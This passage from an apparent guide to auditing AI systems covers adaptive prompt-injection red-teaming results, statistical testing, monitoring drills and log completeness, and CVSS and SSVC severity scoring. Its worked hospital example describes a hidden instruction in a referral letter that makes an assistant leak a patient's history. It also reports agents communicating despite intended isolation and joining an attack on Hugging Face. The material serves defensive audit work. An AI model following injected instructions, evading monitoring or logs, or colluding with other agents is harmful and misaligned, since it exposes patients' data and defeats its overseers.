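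The starting figure of 20% may be far too low for some questions. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. A starting figure of 95% is more realistic when the question is whether anyone at all can make a model follow a hidden instruction. A clean result from the test that detects 60% of flaws would then leave an 88% chance that such an attack exists.

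### Attackers who adapt

The upper bound of 1% applies to attempts like the auditor's. A real attacker who sees one letter fail can change it and try again, so later attempts may soon look nothing like the ones in the test.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, further training, separate filters and checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. The researchers attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, and also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The adapted attacks broke all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the automatic judge.

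Later tests gave similar results. Chen and colleagues collected prompt injections from real websites and tried them on seven agents, with 1,024 tasks per agent. When an injection failed, a program revised it based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| System or defence | Source | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defences that add instructions to the prompt | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
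| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| Agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | CAISI | 11% | 81% |
| Agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Agent running on GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Agent running on Kimi K2 | Chen and colleagues | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and some of their attacks used a filter's confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. Their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how few resources an attacker would need. In the study by Chen and colleagues, part of the increase comes from having 64 attempts instead of one. But an attacker who can send a hospital 64 letters is not especially powerful, so the higher figures are more useful for an audit.

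Fixed attacks can also rank systems in the wrong order. Kimi K2 appeared safer than Claude Sonnet 5 under fixed attacks but was three times as easy to hijack under adaptive ones. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) found in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that a fixed benchmark ranked two defences wrongly on one of their two models. Allowing ten attempts raised attack success by 8 to 40 percentage points. Their own layered defence did best, but an adaptive attacker still defeated it on up to 45% of the harmful behaviours tested. A buyer comparing products by fixed-attack scores could easily pick the weaker one.

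An attack's success also depends on its goal. When an attack had to change data, as it would at the hospital, the success rate of Chen and colleagues' adapted attacks fell to 7.90% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. It was between 59% and 91% for the other five agents.

A clean result can become outdated even if the client changes nothing, because attackers get better tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports tests in which increasingly capable language models, up to Gemini 4 Argon, wrote the attacks. The stronger the attacking model, the less robust the defending models appeared. An auditor should therefore name the attacking model in the report and repeat the test when a much stronger one becomes available.

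Old attacks are a poor test of a new model. In the competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An auditor who reuses attacks that succeeded on an older, weaker model may get a clean result only because the new model can easily resist them.

Some defences have withstood adaptive attack, but how much that shows depends on the quality of the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds against nine defence configurations. The attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. In 15,000 attacks, it got no secrets past a filter that checked the model's responses in ordinary application code. The simple formula puts an upper bound of 0.02% on the success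 rate per attack, but it assumes the attacks were independent, and the attacker built each round on earlier ones. The attacker's success against the other defences is better evidence for the filter, because it shows that the attacker could find weaknesses.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adapted attacks on Progent, a defence that works outside the model, succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks. An attack that does worse after being adapted was probably not adapted very well. The paper rightly concludes that its low figure "may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense".

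### How inconsistent red-teaming has been

In 2024, two companies could both announce that they had red-teamed a model and mean completely different things. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and Claude. It found no agreed definition of red-teaming and no standard for reporting it. In one type of exercise, paid workers or visitors to an event spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the exercises with experts lasted six to seven months.

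With limited time, some testers kept returning to the same easily produced kind of harm and left harder attacks untried. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with behaviour that Feffer and colleagues considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data, which is closer to the concerns of a security audit.

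Feffer and colleagues saw some value in red-teaming. In every exercise, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they objected to treating it as a remedy for every risk, which they said came close to "security theater". They also listed questions for anyone planning an exercise, such as which version to test, what level of risk is acceptable and whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker.

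Recent publications provide some of the missing structure. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and calls for reproducible findings. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. ISO/IEC (2025) published a technical specification on testing AI systems in general.

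Formal standards for red-teaming are further behind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will give guidance on how to plan and carry out red-teaming, but it was still in development in 2026. A best-practice document on evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover red-teaming. Even for automated benchmarks, which are easier to standardise, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A client therefore has to specify the number of attempts, what counts as success and the testers' resources in the contract.

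### Statistics for a tester who adapts

A good tester chooses each case based on earlier results and stops when the answer seems clear, which violates the assumptions of standard significance tests. Someone who runs such a test after every attempt and keeps going will eventually get a "significant" result by chance. Anytime-valid methods allow the tester to choose cases this way and to stop at any point.

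The method that Zhou and colleagues use works like a series of bets. Suppose the hospital claims that no letter has more than a 1% chance of success. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the chance is really 5%. A successful attack multiplies the stake by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a failed one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the hospital is right, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the letters. Three successes within the first 47 attempts would take the stake past 20, so the auditor could stop and report that the claim is false.

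The auditor has no equivalent way to pass a system early. The auditor has to set a maximum number of attempts in advance, and Zhou and colleagues proved that no useful verdict of "passed" is possible before reaching that maximum. If the auditor limits the chance of wrongly passing a flawed system to 5%, the chance of correctly passing a sound one before then is also at most 5%.

A pass also depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations where Zhou and colleagues planted flaws, auditors with weak strategies often passed the flawed system. The statistics were correct for those particular audits, but a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the system was robust. Adaptive strategies found more of the flaws, sometimes after only 20 cases.

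The method is also limited for security work because Zhou and colleagues counted poor performance as a flaw only if it affected a group above a minimum share of inputs, set at 5% in their experiments. That definition suits one of the systems they tested, a program that extracts information from clinical notes, because a whole category of patients might get bad results. But an attacker's carefully written letter could be one input in a million, so a system can pass with no weak group above 5% and still follow that letter's instructions every time.

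### Proofs of robustness

Certified robustness uses a proof instead of trial attacks to show that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's answer. The proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided they stay within the limit.

Randomised smoothing, a widely used method for image classifiers, shows how narrow the limit can be. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, where *p* is more than half. The answer then stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

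R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. In practice, the software estimates *p* from a sample, so the certificate itself has a small chance of being wrong.

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 1, R is about 0.64 if σ is 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies get the same answer. A sticker on a stop sign that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each of their colour values by 0.5 makes a change of size about 43, nearly 70 times the certified limit. The certificate is correct, but it does not apply to the sticker. It also covers only this photograph, as classified by the smoothed classifier, so an auditor should check that the live product uses the smoothing step.

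Training a model to resist attacks has a similar limit and offers no proof. Nasr and colleagues note that the training that has worked for image models protects only against the types of attack it used.

The hospital's claim is hard to put in this form because a hidden instruction can have any length and wording. The hospital could instead limit what the model can do. If the booking software requires the patient to confirm each cancellation on a separate screen, an engineer can verify that rule in ordinary code, and the rule applies whatever the letter contains. The model might still use a false reason to persuade a patient to confirm, so the auditor would need to test for that separately.

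## Checking that monitoring would notice an attack

Some attacks will get past a system's defences, so an auditor also checks whether anyone would notice them. The hospital claimed that its security team would get an alert within 15 minutes if one account opened more than 50 patients' records in an hour. This works only if the software records each access under the right name, a program counts the accesses, and the alert reaches the team.

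### What monitoring covers

Almost every sign of an attack also has innocent explanations:

| What to watch | Possible sign of an attack on the hospital | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | A receptionist's account opens 60 records in an hour | A clinic has moved, and the receptionist is phoning its patients |
| Inputs and outputs | A referral letter contains instructions to cancel an appointment | The doctor wants the patient seen sooner |
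| Tool calls | The assistant cancels a booking that the patient did not mention | The patient wrote an unclear message |
| Model copying | One account sends thousands of slightly different questions | The hospital's own staff are testing the assistant |
| Drift, a change in data or behaviour over time | Cancellations double in a week | It snowed |

The people who handle alerts are part of the monitoring, because somebody has to decide which explanation of an alert is right. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected practitioners' difficulties from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners struggled to combine logs from many machines and to detect drift, and they lacked standards to monitor against. One workshop attendee found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

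Monitoring should also cover events that the system's design is supposed to prevent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating with one another, although the company had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who assumed the isolation worked would have had no reason to look for messages between the agents.

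### Three levels of evidence

| Evidence | What it supports | How monitoring could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A policy requires logs and alerts | The hospital intends to monitor the assistant | Nobody switched the logging on |
| The logs exist and are complete | Investigators could reconstruct an attack afterwards | Nobody looks at the logs until a patient complains |
| Staff noticed planted attacks and responded in time | Staff would probably notice similar attacks | A real attacker uses a different method |

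Control audits often examine only the policy or the logs. For a SOC 2 Type 1 report, the auditor may look only at the written policy and the alert settings. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also inspect log files from selected days and records of staff reviewing alerts. Neither audit normally includes a staged attack. If the logs show no alerts for six months, the auditor cannot tell whether nobody attacked or the alerts were broken.

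*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. This requirement applies from December 2027 for some high-risk uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

### Whether the logs are complete

A log can include every action and still lack details an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records each database call but omits the query and the data returned. The hospital could have a similar problem if its retrieval software uses one shared account. The record system would then log every access under that account's name, so no program could count how many records each receptionist had opened. The auditor should open a few test records through the assistant and check whose name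 appears in the log.

Some actions may be missing from the log. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can summarise a company's files, normally adds an entry to the customer's audit log when it opens a file. In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security-training company, noticed that it sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by chance, but a user could also cause it with a simple request. An auditor who checked only that logging was switched on would have missed the problem.

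Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and fixed it in August without customers having to do anything. It therefore did not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw, and it told Pistachio that it had no plans to disclose the problem. Pistachio's researcher later learned that someone else had reported the flaw a year earlier. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records no direct harm, but this is only mildly reassuring because an investigator would have needed the missing log entries to find any.

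The software that runs an agent usually also writes the only record of what the agent did. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software. They then compared the records of one widely used tool, SWE-agent, with a log kept outside it. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent's record lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent had rejected those calls, for instance because the model sent several at once, and had not recorded the rejections either. An investigator would want to see the rejected calls because they show what the model tried to do.

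Many companies protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so that later edits are detectable. The chain does not help if an entry was false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues made a tool with a hash chain omit a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 more, and the chain passed verification in all 28. Careful reading did not help much either. When they made one alteration in each of 115 records, the AI reader that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while human readers flagged 37% and 10%. Comparison with an outside log worked far better, detecting 64 of 66 alterations in another set of records and raising no false alarms on 84 clean ones.

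The auditor therefore needs a second record that the assistant does not write. Zhao describes a fictional firm whose signed agent log passes every check but lists three emails, while the mail server's log lists four. At the hospital, the auditor can look for each of a week's booking-system changes in the assistant's log, then check that week's log entries against the booking system. A change that appears only in the booking system suggests that the assistant's log is incomplete or that someone else used its account.

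Both records may miss the same action. If they lose entries independently of each other, the auditor can estimate how many are missing from both with a method that biologists use to count fish. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of actions in the two records and *m* the number that appear in both. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the assistant's log contains 900 booking changes, the booking system's records contain 800, and 720 are in both. The booking system recorded 80% of the changes in the assistant's log, so it probably recorded about 80% of all changes. If so, there were about 1,000 changes in total. The two records together contain 980 different changes, so about 20 are missing from both.

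Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying agents' sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that collected the logs. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had failed integrity checks, and counting those as misses gives 269 of 300, just under Theodoro's 90% target. The method also needed a record of the final state of the data, such as the bookings. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

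The estimate can fail without warning when the logs and the final state tend to miss the same actions. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. An attacker who deletes the evidence of particular actions causes this kind of loss, so the method is suitable for estimating accidental gaps but not for ruling out a cover-up.

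### What developers log

An auditor should not assume that developers have logged what a security investigation needs. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 projects on GitHub that used software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They found 2,937 relevant logging statements, which are lines of code that write something to a log, and classified a sample of 340 by what each one recorded:

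| What the statement recorded | Share of the 340 |
|---|---|
| No metric, mostly debugging messages and general information | 73.2% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 14.1% |
| Model performance, such as accuracy | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 3.2% |

Foalem and colleagues concluded that developers do not log metrics for fairness, privacy or the other principles these libraries serve. They also emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects, and 22 replied. Of those, 18 agreed that auditors need a log of how a system protects sensitive data, but only one reported logging the performance of encryption, the security measure the survey asked about.

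The study was about responsible AI rather than attack detection, and 22 replies are too few to represent the field. A web server or cloud provider may record sign-ins and file access even when the project's own code doesn't log them. The results still suggest that developers write logs mainly to debug and improve their models, so the hospital's auditor should list the records needed to investigate each kind of attack and check that each record exists.

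### A drill with 20 planted attacks

The auditor can test the hospital's alert by staging the attack it is supposed to detect. The hospital creates 60 fictional patients, so the drill exposes no real records, and gives the tester a receptionist's account. The tester opens all 60 records within an hour, and does this 20 times on different days, including some nights and weekends. Managers approve the drill, but the security team does not know about it. For each attack, the tester notes when the 51st record opened, when the team received the alert and when someone locked the account.

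Suppose the team gets the alert within 15 minutes in 18 of the 20 attacks. The detection rate is 90%, but with so few attacks the 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%, so the monitoring could be missing almost a third of such attacks. If the team had detected all 20, the lower end would still be only 83%. To raise it to 95%, the team would have to detect 72 attacks out of 72.

The hospital promises an alert every time, so the two misses refute its claim. Their cause matters more than the 90% average. For example, if both missed attacks ran past midnight, the program may restart its count then, so that 30 records before midnight and 30 after never bring the count above 50. An attacker who knew this could avoid the alert every time.

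The claim also doesn't cover what happens after the alert. If the alert arrives at 3 a.m. and nobody reads it until 8, the hospital has still met its claim, even though the thief had five hours to act. A thief who opens 49 records an hour never triggers the alert and can read 392 in an eight-hour shift. The auditor should include some of these slower attacks and report them separately, because they test whether the hospital chose a sensible threshold.

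### False alarms and human review

A drill measures how many attacks the monitoring detects but not how often it raises a false alarm, so a useless alert that went off for every request would pass any drill.

Suppose the assistant grows into a regional service with 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector flags 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This gives 95 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

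95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

The detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of honest requests, but fewer than one in 100 of its alerts are real. There are almost 10,000 honest requests for every malicious one, so false alarms outnumber detected attacks. A buyer who hears only the two rates could easily assume that most alerts are real.

This volume of alerts makes many claims about human review implausible. If a reviewer needs two minutes per alert, checking all 10,094 daily alerts would take 336 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. A team of five could check 1,200 a day. If they chose alerts at random, they would see about 11 of the 100 attacks, even though the detector had flagged 95. Rao and colleagues report the same concern from the literature, that people may be unable to keep up with live monitoring at scale.

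The false-alarm rate has to be very low before reviewing every alert becomes practical:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 336 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 36 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 6.5 hours |

The table assumes that the detector still catches 95% of attacks, but a detector that is harder to trigger usually misses more of them. Another option is to add a second detector. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. The two would probably share some mistakes, though, because an honest but oddly worded message can trigger both.

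When a company says a person reviews every alert, the auditor should ask how many alerts arrive each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. The auditor can estimate what share of alerts are real attacks by investigating a random sample of past alerts. Finding the attacks the detector missed is much harder. In this example, only five of the 989,906 unflagged requests are malicious, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of including any of them. Planted attacks avoid this problem because the tester already knows which requests are malicious.

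## Rating how severe a finding is

An audit of the hospital assistant might produce 20 findings, more than the hospital's engineers can fix in a week. Severity ratings help them decide where to start. The ratings can also determine deadlines, because contracts and company policies often allow days to fix a critical flaw and months to fix a minor one.

Most security reports rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its traits. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical. Reports usually give the base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case and leaves out the likelihood of an attack. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that organisations are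 not supposed to set priorities by the base score alone, though many give it a lot of weight.

### How CVSS builds a score

In version 3.1, which is still common, the rater answers eight questions. Four are about exploitability, meaning how easy the attack is, and the rest are about its impact.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | From where can the attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
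| Attack complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker cannot control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Does the attacker need an account first? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 (the last two rise if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | Must somebody other than the attacker take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Unchanged or changed; this selects the formula |
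| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | How much does the victim lose of each? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The exploitability part is a product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The three kinds of loss combine into a single number:

L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If scope is unchanged, the score is

6.42 × L + Exploitability

and if scope changes, it is

1.08 × [7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15 + Exploitability]

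The result is rounded up to the next tenth and cannot exceed 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit.

### One hidden instruction, scored twice

Suppose the hospital's booking tool has a notes field, and the hospital emails each booking, with its notes, to the practice that referred the patient. The auditor poses as a referring practice and hides an instruction in a referral letter. When the patient asks about the referral, the software retrieves the letter. In 12 of 300 attempts (4%), the model books an extra appointment and copies the patient's medical history into the notes.

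Two competent auditors would probably agree on most of the answers. The letter arrives over a network, and the attacker needs no account on the assistant. The loss of confidentiality is high because the attacker receives a medical history. The loss of integrity is low because a receptionist can easily delete one unwanted booking, and the assistant stays available. Both auditors would therefore calculate L as 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657.

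The auditors could still disagree about the other three answers. One calls the complexity high because the attack usually fails for reasons the attacker cannot control. The other calls it low because an attacker who sends 50 letters has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. They might also disagree about scope, since the assistant and the record system could count as one component because the hospital runs both, or as two because they have separate permissions.

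Whether an attack requires user interaction is more a matter of fact. Somebody other than the attacker has to take part if the model reads a letter only after a patient asks about it, but not if the software has the model summarise every letter on arrival. An auditor who tested only the chat window might not know which way the system works.

With high complexity, a required user action and unchanged scope, exploitability is 1.62 and impact is 4.22. The total is 5.84, which rounds up to 5.9 (Medium). With low complexity, no user action and changed scope, exploitability is 3.89, impact is 4.72 and the score is 9.3 (Critical). The other combinations fall in between:

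| Complexity and user action | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| High complexity, user action required | 5.9 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| High complexity, no user action | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.5 (High) |
| Low complexity, user action required | 7.1 (High) | 8.2 (High) |
| Low complexity, no user action | 8.2 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) |

The same attack on the same patient can therefore get any of three labels. Changing the complexity alone moves it from Medium to High.

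FIRST published version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in 2023. It replaces the earlier formula with a table built from experts' comparisons of sample flaws. Raters can now classify user interaction as passive or active, and a patient who asks an ordinary question fits the passive category. Version 4.0 also drops the scope metric. Raters instead record losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and for any other system (SC, SI, SA). A new metric, attack requirements (AT), covers conditions that affect whether an attack works, such as when it may have to be launched several times before it succeeds.

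| Reading of the finding | CVSS 4.0 vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High complexity, passive user action, one system | AV:N/AC:H/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 6.0 (Medium) |
| Low complexity, no user action, one system | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | 8.8 (High) |
| Low complexity, no user action, record system also affected | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:L/SA:N | 9.2 (Critical) |

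Version 4.0 makes the scope question clearer, but the gap between the two auditors shrinks only from 3.4 points to 3.2. The new metric for attack requirements hardly helps either, because it has only two values, so an attack that works once in ten attempts can get the same rating as one that works once in 10,000. If the first auditor marks attack requirements as present and complexity as high, the score stays at 6.0.

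### Why flaws in a model fit badly

CVSS was designed for flaws in a known piece of software. Spring and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server, looks up its recorded flaws and recommends an update. The hospital's finding can't be tied to one version in this way. Release 3.2 follows the hidden instruction 4% of the time, but the open-weight model it started from may do so too, and release 3.3 may do so 1% or 10% of the time. Engineers can't point to a line of code that needs changing, and "fixed in 3.3" might only mean that the rate fell.

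The harm also depends on what the hospital connects to the model. If the hospital stops emailing the notes field, the attacker no longer receives the medical history. The two scores under version 3.1 then drop from 5.9 to 3.1 and from 9.3 to 5.8, even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, prompt injection could expose a user's Gmail in Comet only because the assistant had access to it. A supplier that gives a flaw in its model one rating for all customers has to guess what each customer will connect to the model.

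CVSS does let customers adjust for this by using its environmental metrics to recalculate a score for their own setting. The hospital could raise the importance of confidentiality or record a weaker impact. But this only works if the customer knows which tools and data the model can reach, and customers still can't enter a success rate.

### A perfect 10 for a training method

In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues considered an extreme case of this problem, a weakness shared by a whole class of models. They worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in the United States, which handles reports of software flaws and had already published a note warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. They asked what would happen if this weakness received a CVE number and a CVSS score, like an ordinary bug.

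One assessment considers a hypothetical attacker who reaches a classifier over a network, automates the attack, and needs neither an account nor anyone's help. Scope, in CVSS terms, changes because a fooled classifier can alter the behaviour of the car or robot around it. The assessment rates the loss of integrity as high, and the loss of availability as high too, because a car that changes lanes after a false reading could crash. The resulting score is 10.0, even with no loss of confidentiality.

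They thought this was "probably not a reasonable CVSS score", or at least out of line with the scores of other flaws. The score could mean that the weakness is exceptionally bad or that CVSS is unsuitable for it. They suspected the latter, partly because people who work on medical devices, robots and industrial controls had already complained about CVSS. The main difficulty is judging the "reasonable worst case", since an algorithm can end up in almost any product. The same weakness scores 5.3 in a program that sorts holiday photographs, where the only impact is a low loss of integrity.

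Even an accurate score might not have led to any repairs. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier is responsible for a patch, and the researchers knew of no secure way to train a model with it. Companies rarely disclose which algorithms their products use, so a customer's scanner could not find the affected products. Spring and colleagues concluded that the weakness seemed to qualify for its own CVE number under the rules. Several of the researchers and their colleagues would still have preferred to list it as a category of weakness, like "buffer overflow", which covers thousands of separate bugs.

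The category is often the better choice for an audit report. The finding "Language models can follow instructions hidden in documents" is true of every assistant that reads documents, so a score for it would be as uninformative as the 10.0 score. Engineers can act on a finding that describes one system, such as "A referral letter can make release 3.2 email a patient's history to an outsider."

### How far people disagree

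Disagreements like the one between the two auditors also occur with ordinary software. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently even for very common types of software flaw. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated in the main survey. Most knew about the system's problems and still found it useful.

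Those bugs were familiar, and raters could copy from a long record of published scores. Raters of prompt injections have far less precedent, so they probably agree less, although the survey did not test this. Raters may also have a stake in the result. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI developers listen to outside researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe they are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for those developers, so this is one side's view.

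An auditor cannot remove disagreement about severity but can make it visible. The report should print the full scoring vector with a reason for each answer, so that readers can object to a specific reason, such as "high complexity, because 288 of 300 attempts failed". A score of 5.9 on its own doesn't show them the judgments behind it.

### Three language models as raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan's *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems* (2024) is the most direct test of CVSS on attacks against language models. They rated 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They used four systems: CVSS; DREAD, an older scheme that averages ratings such as damage and reproducibility; OWASP's Risk Rating; and SSVC, a set of decision trees. They then measured how much the ratings varied across attacks.

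The answers varied little, even between attacks as different as a poisoned training set and a one-line jailbreak, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the questions do not suit attacks on language models. Questions with a fixed list of context-specific answers, like those in CVSS, were the worst at distinguishing the attacks, and more general questions were better. The researchers called for new, more flexible scoring systems.

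GPT-4o, a Llama 3.2 model and Perplexity AI produced the ratings, because experts would have needed months or longer to rate 56 attacks by hand under four scoring systems. For each question, Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three models' answers, rounded the result and reviewed the models' reasoning.

This method weakens the conclusion considerably. Averaging alone reduces variation. If three raters give one attack 9, 5 and 1 and another 5, 5 and 5, both average 5, which hides the disagreement about the first. Language models may also tend to give similar ratings to anything described as an attack on a language model. The two researchers who checked the answers had set out to test the hypothesis that the old systems fit poorly, and no independent experts rated the same attacks.

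Mansour Bahar and Wazan also tested the models on nine ordinary software flaws that people had already rated. The models' CVSS answers differed from the human ones for two of the nine flaws, but their SSVC answers differed for eight. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe the ratings as closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. That may explain why a once-active attack is now rated as less active, but it does not easily explain why the models rated the technical impact of three flaws as partial when people had rated it as total. The good CVSS result is also less reassuring than it looks. Those scores had been public for years, so the models may have reproduced them from their training data, which they could not do for the 56 new attacks because those had no published scores.

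Even if the ratings were perfect, low variation among them would not prove that the scoring system is bad. Most jailbreaks arrive over a network, need no special privileges and cause no outage, so their ratings on those points should match. Showing that CVSS fails would require finding attacks that differ in the harm they do but get the same score. The hospital's finding is one such case, because its score is the same whether the attack works 4% or 40% of the time, provided the auditor still calls the complexity high.

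### Decision trees and labels instead of scores

Spring and colleagues thought SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) would be easier to adapt to machine learning. They were not neutral, since Spring had led the work that proposed SSVC. It uses a decision tree instead of a formula. The rater answers a few questions in order, and each answer selects a branch, until the tree ends in an action. Suppliers and customers use different trees because they have different decisions to make.

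The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a decision tree with four questions. For the hospital's finding, the answer on exploitation is "proof of concept", because the auditor has a working letter but no criminal is known to have used one. The technical impact is "partial", because the attacker does not control the whole assistant. The rater must then decide whether an attacker could automate the attack and how badly it would affect the hospital's work and people's well-being.

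If the hospital rates that effect as medium, the result is "Track", which means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule. If it rates the effect as high, the result depends on whether the attack can be automated. If the attack needs a hand-written letter for each patient, the result is "Track*", which adds closer monitoring. If a program could send the attack to thousands of patients, the result is "Attend", which means fixing the flaw sooner than usual.

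A decision tree has advantages over a score of 5.9 or 9.3, because the hospital's managers can discuss how much harm a leaked medical history would do and see which answer changed the outcome. But two raters can still disagree about automation, and the tree has no branch for an attack that works 4% of the time. The hospital could write its own tree with a branch that, for example, separates attacks likely to succeed within 100 attempts from the rest.

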